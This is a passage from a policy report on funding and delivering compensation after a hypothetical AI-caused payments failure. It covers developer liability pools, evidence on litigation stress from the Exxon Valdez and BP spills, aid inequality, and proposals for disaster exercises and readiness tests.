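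*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the blueprint by Trout and colleagues, is mainly a plan for making private insurance work. Its eight parts run from collecting incident data to handling claims, and it predicts that large companies could buy billions of dollars' worth of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. For now, it advises insurers to exclude risks they cannot yet cover, such as losses from the failure of another company's model. This is prudent for insurers, but it could leave the payments firm in the worked case without cover, because a change in the developer's model was half of the cause. For catastrophes, the blueprint suggests a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

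Many of the people making these proposals have a commercial interest in them.

| Proposal | Who supplies the money | Interests behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurer | AI developers | All three authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance |
| Compulsory insurance | Private insurers | Weil also contributed to the blueprint |
| Government as last-resort insurer | Government, which charges developers fees | Trout later joined AIUC |
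| CSIS's four measures | Insurers, then developers, then government | Fathom, which devised the verification bodies, paid for the report |
| Insurance blueprint | Private insurers, with other arrangements for catastrophes | Its 37 authors include staff of AIUC, insurers, a large broker, Anthropic and OpenAI |

Trout says that the research behind the January article was finished before the move to AIUC and that the company did not pay for it. Still, AIUC would probably gain customers from most of the proposals. That doesn't make them wrong, and few people outside the industry know how to price such risks, but the parts that sceptics also support deserve more trust. The best example is collecting incident data, which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two prominent critics of relying on insurers to regulate AI, want governments to make compulsory.

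### Would protection make developers careless?

People who are insured against a loss have less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Sharing the cost of accidents among developers could have the same effect.

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million a year on extra tests that reduce the yearly chance of a $700 million loss from 2% to 1%. The tests save $7 million a year on average, so they are worth running. A developer that must pay the whole loss will run them. If ten developers share every loss equally, the same developer saves only $700,000 a year and has no financial reason to run the tests.

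Fees based on risk can correct this. If the pool charges the developer $3 million a year less for running the tests, the developer gains $1 million and the pool still comes out ahead. But somebody has to judge how much the tests reduce the risk, and that judgement will be rough for a technology that changes every few months. Trout replies that even crude pricing helps, because a developer that does more risky work will pay more. This is true, but crude pricing encourages developers to do less risky work rather than to do the same work more carefully.

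A pool can also pay victims first and then recover the money from a careless member. In this example, the other nine developers would reclaim their $630 million, and the one at fault would again bear the whole loss. Recovery works only if that developer can pay and investigators can prove what it did. The prospect of having to repay also gives the developer a reason to obstruct the investigation. It would be sensible to limit recovery to clear breaches, such as skipping a test the pool requires.

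Insurers can also inspect their customers. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, and Trout credits them with part of a more than tenfold fall in critical incidents. Their contribution is hard to establish because government inspectors and an industry safety institute were working on the same plants.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have encouraged ransomware attacks by reimbursing ransoms. Trout points out that these insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on certain protections, so inspection may have just taken a long time to develop. Inspection works better when the insurer has a lot of its own money at stake and few customers to watch. An insurer covering ten AI developers is closer to that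 position than one covering thousands of small businesses.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal that would make developers share any liability that one of them cannot pay, partly to give each a reason to care about the others' safety. Developers might monitor one another well because they understand the technology, but they could also use safety complaints to hold back a rival.

Even without a pool, a developer often could not pay for the harm it causes, although the objection about carelessness assumes that it would. If the developer in this example were worth $100 million, it could lose no more than that. The extra tests would then save it at most $1 million a year, so it would not buy them even without a pool. A pool with risk-based fees would improve such a company's incentive to be careful.

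The objection is strongest against a cap on what the company at fault must pay. The Price-Anderson Act has such a cap, which critics call a subsidy. Supporters answer that nobody would have built reactors without it. AI developers have raised huge sums with no cap, so they cannot make the same argument. A law for AI should therefore limit only what the other members contribute, and leave the company that caused the harm liable for as much as it can pay. A government backstop should likewise begin only after the industry has paid a large share. Trout and colleagues warn that the federal terrorism insurance programme, whose yearly loss-estimating exercise many people want to copy for AI, has in practice worked as a subsidy.

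### Sharing $800 million among ten developers

Suppose ten large developers belong to a pool, and the payments firm has $100 million of insurance that covers the failure. The pool must cover the other $700 million, so each developer pays $70 million. If the insurer doesn't pay because of an AI exclusion, the pool must cover all $800 million, and each developer pays $80 million. Victims receive the same amount either way, as long as every developer pays.

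| | Insurance pays $100 million | An exclusion removes the insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Each of ten developers pays | $70 million | $80 million |
| Left unpaid if one is bankrupt | $70 million | $80 million |
| Each of the other nine pays, if they cover the gap | $77.8 million | $88.9 million |

If one developer is bankrupt and nobody covers its share, victims get about 91 cents per dollar of loss with the insurance and 90 cents without it. The pool's rules must settle in advance who covers the shortfall. A 5% surcharge, like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, would raise only $31.5 million from the other nine developers, less than half of the missing $70 million. The nuclear pool's second layer pays out the premiums it actually receives, and American Nuclear Insurers has a contingent liability to provide some of the money itself if owners do not pay.

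For AI, the other nine developers should cover the gap up to a fixed limit, and the government should pay the rest and claim it back in the bankruptcy. Suppose no developer can owe more than $85 million for one event. Nine developers could then cover the full $700 million. If the insurance were also missing, the gap would be $800 million, of which they would pay $765 million and the government $35 million. The limit matters because several developers could fail together, for example if investors suddenly lost confidence in AI. If three of the ten were bankrupt and the insurance paid out, the other seven would each owe $100 million without a limit. With the $85 million limit, they would pay $595 million in total and the government would pay $105 million.

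The developer whose model failed is the developer most likely to go bankrupt, because its customers may leave and other claimants will sue it. The pool will therefore probably recover little from it in the cases where recovery matters most.

Equal shares would be hard on small developers. If contributions followed revenue and one company had half of the ten developers' combined revenue, it would pay $350 million and the others an average of about $39 million. This is fairer, but the pool would depend heavily on one company. If that company failed, the other nine would pay an average of about $78 million each, twice their normal share. Any limit on contributions would also have to rise with revenue, because a limit of $85 million for every member would cancel most of the largest company's $350 million share.

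Pool membership is harder to define for AI than for nuclear power. CSIS notes that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, while AI models run inside millions of business processes. A pool of developers avoids part of this difficulty because developers are far fewer than users. A draft federal bill defines large frontier developers as those that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the pool could use the same definition. That definition would miss small companies and foreign developers whose models anyone can download. Victims of those models would still need compensation from the pool or the government, and pool members would reasonably object to paying for companies that had contributed nothing.

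The law must also define exactly what event allows the pool to collect. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, before settling in January 2024. The draft trigger for the worked case avoids a similar argument over whether AI played a part, because it depends on missed payments and a decision by the governor. The pool could start paying after that decision and recover the money from someone else if investigators found that AI was not involved.

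Finally, the money has to arrive in time. If developers paid at the same yearly rate as reactor owners, with an annual limit of about 16% of the maximum, the pool would collect about $109 million in the first year and need more than six years to raise $700 million. With a government loan, the compensation scheme could start paying tenants at once. Borrowing the whole $700 million for a year at 5% interest would cost $35 million, or $3.5 million for each developer. The pool should arrange the loan before a failure, when lenders can still expect all ten members to repay it.

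## Preventing further harm during a long recovery

A loan arranged in advance would let the compensation scheme start paying promptly, but claiming compensation can itself damage people's health and set neighbours against one another. Researchers have studied this most closely in Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town of about 2,350 people. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into nearby Prince William Sound, and the lawsuits lasted roughly two decades.

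### The Exxon Valdez lawsuits

*Long-Term Community Impacts of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Picou and Martin, 2007) reports that Exxon's lawyers questioned thousands of claimants under oath and demanded tax returns and business records. In 1994 a jury awarded about $5 billion in punitive damages, which punish a company rather than cover losses. Exxon appealed repeatedly, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court cut the award to $507.5 million.

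Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004), in *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community*, examined how people were coping three and a half years after the spill, before the trial had begun. They used a structural model, which estimates how several possible causes affect one another as well as the outcome. Being a party to a lawsuit and feeling stressed by the litigation were both prominent sources of psychological stress about the spill and of the belief that it had damaged the community. The model allowed for other explanations, such as disrupted work, lost trust in institutions and fear of another spill. However, the 1992 Cordova survey recorded stress scores for only 163 people, 74 of them litigants.

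The researchers measured stress with seven questions about unwanted thoughts and feelings over the past week, scored from 0 to 35. These are the average scores from the surveys that covered both groups.

| Year | Litigants | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| 1992 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 2000 | 14.7 | 6.9 |
| 2006 | 16.2 | 11.3 |

Litigants were already more than five points worse off than other residents in 1991, three years before the trial, so the long appeals cannot have created most of the gap. The gap had widened by 2000 and then narrowed because other residents' scores rose too.

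Stronger evidence that the lawsuits contributed to stress comes from comparing its predictors across years. In 1992, litigants and people who worked in fishing were both more stressed than others, by about the same amount. By 2000, people who worked in fishing were no longer clearly more stressed, but the link between stress and being a litigant had nearly doubled in strength.

For the 17-year follow-up, interviewers telephoned 372 adults in spring 2006, and 38% were still pursuing claims against Exxon. Litigants scored 15.0 for depression on a scale from 0 to 70, compared with 8.4 for other residents. But once Picou and Martin allowed for people's losses, age and other differences, being a litigant no longer predicted stress about the spill. The best predictor was "litigation disruption", which they measured by asking whether people agreed that the lawsuit still caused their family stress,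 that it had brought back unpleasant memories of the spill, and that they had spent too much time with lawyers. This finding is partly circular, since anyone troubled by memories of the spill would score highly on both measures.

Picou and Martin overstate the harm from the legal delay when they suggest it may have become a more significant disaster than the spill. The herring fishery had been closed for 11 of the 17 years, and people with larger economic losses were more stressed whatever their part in the lawsuit. Only 23% of those who answered said the litigation still caused them stress. Picou and Martin also call Exxon's appeals frivolous, but the courts eventually cut the award by about nine-tenths. Claimants still had to wait, whether or not the appeals had merit.

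### Corrosive communities

After a hurricane, neighbours often share food and help one another rebuild. But researchers who study human-made disasters describe a "corrosive community", in which people become angry, isolated and distrustful. Picou and colleagues took the term from earlier work by William Freudenburg and Timothy Jones. The Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado adds that people feel less goodwill towards one another and stop returning favours.

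One reason is that a technological disaster leaves more to argue about. Everyone can see a flattened house, but residents may disagree for years about how badly oil has harmed the fish and who is to blame (Sandifer and Walker, 2018, *Enhancing Disaster Resilience by Reducing Stress-Associated Health Impacts*). Money is another reason. In the summer of 1989, Exxon's clean-up paid some Alaskans well and others nothing, and the two groups fell out.

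A compensation fund outside the courts does not necessarily prevent this. Mayer, Running and Bergstrand (2015), in *Compensation and Community Corrosion*, studied Gulf of Mexico communities after the 2010 BP spill, where residents compared their payments and competed over them. Employees often received money while their employers were still struggling through a longer process. Locals called those who seemed to profit unfairly "spillionaires". Ritchie, Gill and Long (2018), in *Mitigating Litigating*, surveyed 1,216 residents of coastal Alabama in 2013 and found that taking part in claims, settlements or lawsuits was among the strongest contributors to intrusive stress.

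Even in Cordova, community ties were only partly damaged. In 2006, 64% of residents who gave an opinion said the community had become more fragmented since the spill, but 94% still thought it was a good place to raise children. A United Nations University account describes Cordova as "already a conflict-ridden town" before 1989, and says it may look worse than other towns because researchers have collected more data there.

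### What 66 studies found

For *Psychosocial impacts of post-disaster compensation processes* (2024), Brooks, Rogers and colleagues searched for research on every kind of disaster and found 66 studies. Of these, 24 dealt with litigation, and the rest mostly covered government aid and compensation funds. The studies were split fairly evenly between natural and human-made disasters. Brooks and colleagues rated 32 as good or very good and five as poor.

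People complained about much the same things whichever process they had been through:

- They had to complete long forms and find documents that a fire or flood had destroyed.
- They waited so long that some lived in mouldy homes or went without an income.
- They received little information, or conflicting information, about what they could claim.
- Several agencies dealt with them separately and cooperated poorly.
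- Awards differed between people in apparently identical situations, and nobody explained why.

Some people said that claiming was as distressing as the disaster. The statistical evidence is more mixed. Several studies found that litigants had more depression or post-traumatic stress, but another found no difference on most measures. People who were satisfied with the process, or who had no unresolved claims, tended to be in better health. In the BP case, claimants spoke well of the quick final payments.

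Few of the 66 studies followed people over time, and most of those that did concerned litigation after human-made disasters. Angry claimants may also have been more willing to take part. The review is therefore a better guide to what people dislike about claiming than to how much claiming harms them.

### Are claimants different from the start?

People who sue have often lost more than people who do not. Litigants in Cordova reported larger economic losses than their neighbours, and a fisherman who has lost an income would probably be more distressed than a teacher who has not, even if neither sued. People who are already ill or anxious may also be more likely to claim. Researchers cannot randomly choose who sues, so they have to adjust for these differences as well as they can.

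Studies of road accidents provide larger samples. *Effects of seeking compensation on the psychological health and recovery* (2020) followed 2,019 injured adults for a year, of whom 35% claimed compensation. At the first interview, claimants already had worse injuries and poorer health. After adjustment, claiming was still linked to post-traumatic stress but not to depression, and people's physical difficulties explained that link. The study concluded that seeking compensation "is not necessarily harmful" to psychological health, though its one-year follow-up was short compared with the Exxon case. In a different group of crash victims, *The association between seeking financial compensation and injury recovery* reports that claimants recovered less well than non-claimants, although the two groups had been in similar health before the crash, at least on the available measures, which were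 mainly physical.

How stressful the claims process is may matter more. Genevieve Grant and colleagues interviewed 332 Australian claimants six years after injuries had put them in hospital. About a third had found it very stressful to work out what they needed to do, and 30% had found delays very stressful. Claimants who reported high stress had more disability, anxiety and depression, and most of these differences remained after the researchers allowed for how prone to stress people were. However, the claimants were relying on memory, and people who are still in pain may remember the process as more stressful than it was. Grant suggested reducing delays and giving claimants better information about the process and their entitlements, according to Medical Xpress' *Stressful compensation claims contribute to poor recovery* (2014).

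This evidence is good enough to justify making claims easier, but not discouraging people from claiming, since many who didn't claim would still be distressed and would also be poorer.

### How aid can widen inequality

*Damages Done* (Howell and Elliott, 2019) followed 3,408 Americans from 1999 to 2013 and compared changes in their wealth with natural hazard damage in their counties. The published figures are for women, one per household, but results for men were similar. The table gives the estimated average change in wealth for otherwise similar people.

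| | County with $100,000 of damage | County with $10 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| White | +$26,000 | +$126,000 |
| Black | +$19,000 | −$27,000 |
| Latino | +$72,000 | −$29,000 |

As damage rose, homeowners also gained while renters lost, and graduates did better than people who had left school early. More federal aid was associated with more inequality, even among counties with the same damage. Compared with residents of the same race in counties that received $1,000 from FEMA, white residents of counties that received $900 million gained about $55,000 more, while Black residents ended up about $82,000 worse off.

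Howell and Elliott knew how much aid each county received, but not how much each person received, so they could not show that aid made anyone poorer. Their plausible explanation is that most aid restores property, so it goes to people who had property, while renters may lose their jobs, have to move or face higher rents because there are fewer homes. Differences in private insurance explained little of the pattern.

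A compensation scheme that pays only for documented losses can leave out people who have no records. It would favour a shopkeeper whose accountant can prove a lost week's trade over a cleaner who works for cash and may have no proof of a lost job. Brooks and colleagues describe people who could not prove they owned a family home because nobody had ever transferred the deeds, and others who stayed away from aid centres for fear of deportation. After Hurricane Katrina, officials stopped accepting paper applications, which shut out people without a phone or internet access.

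Small obstacles to claiming compensation add up. Suppose 100,000 people in the worked case have knock-on losses, and one in 20 drops out at each of four steps: learning about the scheme, filling in the form, finding a document and answering a follow-up letter. About 18,500 people would then receive nothing, leaving $74 million of losses unpaid at an average of $4,000 each. Those who drop out would mostly be people who can't take a morning off work to deal with a claim.

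### Procedures that make claiming easier

Assigning each household one caseworker would spare people from explaining their situation to every agency. American governments have paid for this after several hurricanes, but there is little evidence on the results. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reviewed such programmes after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita and found heavy caseloads and poor coordination. Some families may have had several caseworkers while others had none. The office recommended evaluating whether the programmes helped.

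In the worked case, caseworkers should concentrate on the 30,000 people with losses of about $8,500. If each caseworker handles 50 households, the scheme needs 600 caseworkers for about four months. At $80,000 a year each, they would cost $16 million, which is $10 million more than the short advice sessions they would replace. These claimants would already have received $3,000 each, so the caseworkers would secure more compensation than they cost if they kept about 2,900 people, or one in ten, from abandoning the remaining $5,500. The scheme could not hire 600 people in a day, so it could choose by lottery which households got a caseworker first. After a month, it could compare stress and abandoned claims between households with a caseworker and those still waiting, which would avoid the problem that has troubled research on litigants.

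If agencies shared a single application, claimants would have fewer steps to complete. For years FEMA made many disaster survivors apply for a government loan before it would consider them for certain grants, even if they had no hope of repaying it. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the rule confused people, and FEMA dropped it in 2024. For the payments failure, one form could cover rent relief, emergency benefits and compensation. The law should bar agencies from using the information on it for immigration enforcement or debt collection, because otherwise some of the poorest victims will not fill it in. Claimants should also be able to apply on paper.

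*Technological Disasters, Litigation Stress, And The Use Of Alternative Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* (Marshall, Picou and Schlichtmann, 2004) recommends avoiding court through methods such as mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides reach an agreement. After Katrina, Louisiana and Mississippi offered mediation to homeowners in dispute with their insurers, and most mediated cases settled. That does not show that the settlements were fair, so claimants in mediation should have a free adviser, as well as the early payment already proposed for people who dispute an offer.

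Acknowledging the wrong takes few resources, but the wording matters. In a 2003 experiment by the law professor Jennifer Robbennolt, 145 people imagined that a cyclist had injured them and offered to pay their medical bills. Of those who received no apology, 52% were inclined to accept the offer, compared with 73% when the cyclist apologised and accepted responsibility, and 35% when the cyclist only expressed sympathy. The scenario was hypothetical, and the groups were small enough that the lower figure for sympathy alone may be partly due to chance. The payments firm should still avoid saying only that it is sorry for any inconvenience. It could instead write to tell each person that the firm's failure made their payment late and that they did nothing to cause the delay.

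Support also needs to continue after reporters leave. Brooks and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which compensation made no difference to people's stress for three years. In the fourth, stress was significantly higher among those whose payments confirmed they could never go home, and among those who had received almost nothing. In 1996 and 1997, Cordova ran a programme to reduce stress, and litigants' average score fell from 15.7 in 1995 to 13.4 in 1997. But the 1995 figure comes from only 12 people, so the fall is weak evidence that the programme worked.

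The simplest safeguard is to set the money aside at the start. The US health programme for people exposed to dust from the World Trade Center is authorised to run until 2090, but Congress set it up only after years of campaigning. In the worked case, if 5% of the 100,000 people with knock-on losses each needed $1,500 of counselling over five years, the counselling would cost $7.5 million. The draft trigger keeps the recovery lead in place for only two years, so another agency would then have to take over the counselling budget.

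### Would victims of an AI failure react the same way?

Cordova's fishing families lived in one town, depended on the same fish and met one another at the harbour. Contexts' *The BP Disaster as an Exxon Valdez Rerun* argues that such communities are especially vulnerable because their income, social life and culture all depend on a natural resource. The victims of an AI failure may share only a supplier they had never heard of. Their losses may also end sooner, since missing wages can arrive within weeks, whereas Prince William Sound's herring had still not recovered after 17 years.

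The findings about delay, paperwork and poor information should apply almost unchanged to an AI failure. Grant's claimants were strangers injured in separate accidents across three Australian states, yet they found the same parts of the process stressful as oil-spill victims did. The general finding on inequality should also apply, because any scheme that requires documents favours people who keep them. Howell and Elliott's dollar figures should not, since they reflect 14 years of changes in property and savings.

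Corrosive communities are the least certain to reappear. In the worked case, most people would never learn how much strangers elsewhere in the state had received. But if a small town's main employer used the payments firm, all its staff would miss their wages in the same week and would soon compare awards. Strangers can also compare awards online. Publishing the fixed sums and the reasons for larger awards would at least make the differences look less arbitrary.

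Scattered victims also each risk believing they are the only one, as many Horizon victims did, a danger Cordova's residents largely escaped. A scheme for a slow failure like Horizon should offer to put claimants in touch with each other, and pay for a meeting room or an online forum that neither the government nor the companies run.

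## Testing the plan

Many organisations never check whether the resources promised in their plans, such as a claimants' forum, a standby loan or a list of reserve assessors, would be available after a failure. Checking takes much longer than writing the promises, which a planner can do in an afternoon.

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined how companies and governments plan for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war. Clarke found that their plans had no chance of working but made the organisations look in control, and called them "fantasy documents". Guillén (2001) explains in a review of the book that organisations write them largely to reassure other people.

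The phrase came out of research in Valdez, the Alaskan port where the oil pipeline ends. Clarke recalls on the University of Chicago Press website that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The company that ran the pipeline terminal did have a spill plan, in which it promised to have equipment on the scene within about five hours. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the company's response barge was out of service, and the equipment took about 14 hours to arrive.

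Clarke mostly chose disasters that planners had little experience of, so the book doesn't show that every plan is a fantasy. A town that floods every few years soon learns whether its sandbags are in the right place. A major AI failure is closer to Clarke's cases, because planners must borrow figures from other events or guess them. In the worked case, making the first compensation payments within 10 working days depends on each clerk checking 40 claims a day, a rate that nobody has tested by timing a clerk.

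Even a realistic plan may fail if people cannot carry it out. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who studied disasters for decades, treated planning for a disaster and managing one as separate skills, and compared them to strategy and tactics. In *Research Based Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, he gives ten principles for each and argues that an outsider can judge the quality of planning before a disaster happens.

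Managing is harder to judge in advance. The first criterion in Quarantelli's *Ten Criteria For Evaluating the Management of Community Disasters* is whether officials can distinguish the demands of the disaster from those their own response creates. For example, a payments failure leaves people without wages, and the response may then pay thousands of people twice because two agencies both tried to help. A document can't show whether staff would notice the double payments while working through a backlog, so an observer has to watch them try.

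### Hurricane Pam, 2004

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. Louisiana officials asked FEMA in 2000 to pay for a plan for a direct hit, but the money for an exercise came only in 2004, leaving about six weeks to prepare. With so little time, the organizers had participants draft the plan while they worked through an imaginary storm called Pam, rather than writing it beforehand and then testing it, as planners usually do.

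More than 300 people took part that July. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a Senate committee's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, the scenario included citywide flooding, 67,000 deaths, at least 200,000 people needing evacuation after the storm, and hospitals with failing generators. Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. It killed fewer than 2,000 people, but the scenario was right about the flooding, the stranded residents and the hospitals.

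The officials had foreseen most of the problems, but they had not finished preparing for them.

- FEMA thought the first proposal, which covered 14 topics, was too expensive. State officials cut six, including evacuation before the storm, which other plans already covered. The scenario simply assumed that more than a million residents had left, according to FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004).
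- Organisers postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. That was about 1% of what FEMA had committed to the project by the time Katrina arrived. The two follow-up sessions eventually took place in July and August 2005, and the second ended five days before the storm.
- At the July session, participants reported being "less than 10% done" with planning how to transport people. They agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be ready 50 hours before a storm, although a FEMA official had estimated a need for 5,000 buses a day. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the rest.

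After Hurricane Katrina, rescuers took thousands of people to the nearest dry ground, as the draft plan proposed. Other teams were supposed to collect them. Many waited for days without food or water because there was no transport.

Pam was still useful. FEMA's staff passed copies of the draft around, and doctors used its system of medical staging areas. The head of the firm that ran the exercise told senators that it had helped save lives, which is plausible, though the firm had an interest in saying so. The draft was realistic, unlike Clarke's fantasy documents, but nobody had made one person responsible for each unfinished task. FEMA's director, Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans were the people best able to find $15,000 or order buses, but a senator complained that they had not taken part (Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill*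 (2006)).

### AI exercises so far

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first AI exercise with private companies in June 2024. It was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary event. CISA said more than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a security incident involving an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the participants included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, and that CISA did not disclose what the incident was. A second exercise that September simulated an incident in financial services.

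CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives aims for sharing information and working together on security incidents, but none for compensation. The playbook that CISA based on the two exercises and published in January 2025 mainly explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents. As of November 2026, CISA had no place on the White House's AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

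Several exercises in 2026 dealt with related problems. The G7's cyber experts finished a cross-border exercise for the financial sector in May (Bank of Canada, 2026, *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)*). In a July war game, members of Congress responded to AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

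In October, Japan's finance minister said that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, but officials gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). France, which held the G7 presidency, mentioned only a discussion of how advanced AI affects cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen collective preparedness in its statement on the meeting, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*.

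Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have also been working through what would happen after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating Congress, because the companies expect a political backlash and want to influence the laws that follow.

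Banks come closer to planning for an aftermath. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that they have worked on how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a large attack. Mills mentions no plans for paying people who lose money, and finds the extent of federal planning unclear. The Future Society, a non-profit that tests with officials how existing AI laws would work in a crisis, says that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

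None of these published accounts describes players deciding compensation claims. Some players may still have done so, since organisers rarely publish their scenarios. A four-hour exercise barely gives players time to contain a simulated attack, so an exercise about the aftermath has to start at a later point in the scenario.

### An exercise from day 3 to month 12

The exercise for the worked case starts on the Wednesday, when 400,000 people have missed a payment and the recovery lead has just received emergency powers. It takes two days and about 40 people. At $300 a day each, their time costs $24,000, and preparation would probably cost more than that.

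1. Invite the people who would do the work. They include the recovery lead and a deputy, the benefit agency, two employers, the payments firm, the developer, a bank, an insurer and the attorney-general's office. Ten benefit claimants and a tenants' adviser play the public, and a local journalist asks questions.
2. Ban imaginary resources. A player who says "the bank would send us the records" must show the agreement or telephone the bank. In New Orleans, this rule would have exposed the missing bus drivers in minutes.
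3. Jump forward through the year. A control team introduces the events in the table below, which players have not seen.
4. Do some of the work for real. Clerks check 50 mock claims against the clock, and staff send $1 payments to volunteers.
5. Have observers record who made each decision, how long it took, which legal power they used and what information they lacked.
6. Give every failure a named owner, a budget and a deadline, and repeat that part of the exercise within 90 days.

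| Time | Event | Decision to record |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | The payments firm's lawyer refuses to release payment records, citing privacy | Who orders their release, and whom staff pay until the records arrive |
| Day 5 | Staff have sent 300,000 emergency payments, but the public message gave 400,000 | Who corrects the number, and how quickly |
| Day 6, 2 a.m. | Emergency powers expire in six hours, and nobody can reach the governor | Who can confirm them |
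| Day 10 | The developer offers a repaired model, and the firm wants to switch its agents back on | Who approves this, and after what test |
| Day 36 | The powers lapse, but 40,000 people are still waiting for their original payment | Whether to ask the legislature for 30 more days |
| Month 3 | The firm's insurer refuses to pay because of an AI exclusion | Who funds next week's awards |
| Month 6 | The payments firm goes bankrupt, and the recovery lead resigns | Who keeps the firm's records, and what the successor can learn from written notes alone |
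| Month 12 | A newspaper finds that two tenants with the same loss received $3,000 and $9,000 | Whether to reopen earlier claims, and who tells the claimants |

The mock claims test the assumption that a clerk can check 40 claims in an eight-hour day, which allows 12 minutes for each. If a check takes 20 minutes, a clerk can do only 24 a day, and 250 clerks will need nearly 17 working days, instead of 10, to make 100,000 first payments. A planner who learns this beforehand can hire more clerks or shorten the form.

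Having the deputy take over at month 6 of the scenario with only written notes tests whether the recovery depends on one person's memory, though a two-day exercise cannot reproduce a year of tiredness and staff turnover.

### A readiness table

An exercise shows how people cope with one scenario, so planners also need routine tests that different people can repeat and compare from year to year. The table lists a suggested test for each task, with proposed pass marks that planners should adjust. Some financial regulators are considering similar ideas. For example, the Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) has sections on completing unfinished work after a disruption and on testing recovery.

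| Task | Test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a recovery lead | All the agencies and companies have signed an agreement naming the lead and a deputy, and one of the two answers an unannounced night-time call within 15 minutes | Regulator, auditor |
| Starting the recovery | Given a mock count of 100,000 late payments, the emergency director issues a written decision within 12 hours | Auditor |
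| Keeping services running | With no warning to its staff, the payments firm sends 2,000 real payments through its fallback within four hours | Company, regulator |
| Informing the public | Staff send a message and then a correction to test phones within 30 minutes, and eight out of ten benefit claimants can say what it tells them to do | Company, auditor |
| Preserving evidence | An outsider picks 20 payments at least 60 days old, and the developer, firm and bank produce matching records within two days | Regulator, auditor |
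| Settling who pays first | A law or signed contract names the company, and no cap limits what it can recover from the others | Company, regulator, auditor |
| Compensating people | Fifty mock claimants each receive a first interim payment of $1 within 14 days of applying | Auditor |
| Providing the money | The lender transfers $1 million of the standby loan within five working days of a request | Regulator, auditor |
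| Preventing further harm | At least 19 of 20 volunteers without internet access complete a claim, giving their details only once | Auditor |

A company can test its own systems more often and at lower cost than anyone else, but it also judges the results and may choose a quiet day for the test. A financial regulator can make a payments firm run a test on a busy day and compare the result with those of the firm's competitors. It usually has no authority over a benefit agency or a compensation scheme, so it cannot test the whole chain. An outside auditor can do so if everyone involved agrees to give it access, but the agreement may leave out awkward subjects, as METR's terms with OpenAI left out the company's safeguards. A state auditor with a legal right to see records would be better than a hired firm for testing public bodies.

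### Why passing may mislead

Small tests can miss common faults. If all 2,000 payments in the fallback test arrive, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 3,000 of the 2 million people, by the same statistical rule that applies to rare AI incidents. If all 50 mock claimants receive their dollar, the failure rate could be as high as about 6%, or 6,000 of the 100,000 real claimants. Mock claimants also tend to have complete paperwork and no urgent need for the money, so the rate for real claimants may be higher.

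Organisations can also pass each test separately but fail when they have to do everything at once. A benefit agency might count the same people among the 1,000 staff who send emergency payments and the 250 clerks who check claims. FedScoop's commentary *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) makes a similar point about cybersecurity, that a completed assessment cannot establish that defences and response procedures will work together. Auditors should ask for the names of the staff in each test and look for duplicates. They should also treat every pass as expired after a year, because people change jobs and contracts lapse.

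*Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that officials often write "lessons learned" reports to prove that somebody has done something about a disaster, and that it is difficult to check whether anyone learned from it. Reports on exercises can become fantasy documents too, but learning is easier to check because organisers can repeat the exercise. If clerks took 20 minutes per claim in March, organisers can time them again in June and publish both figures.
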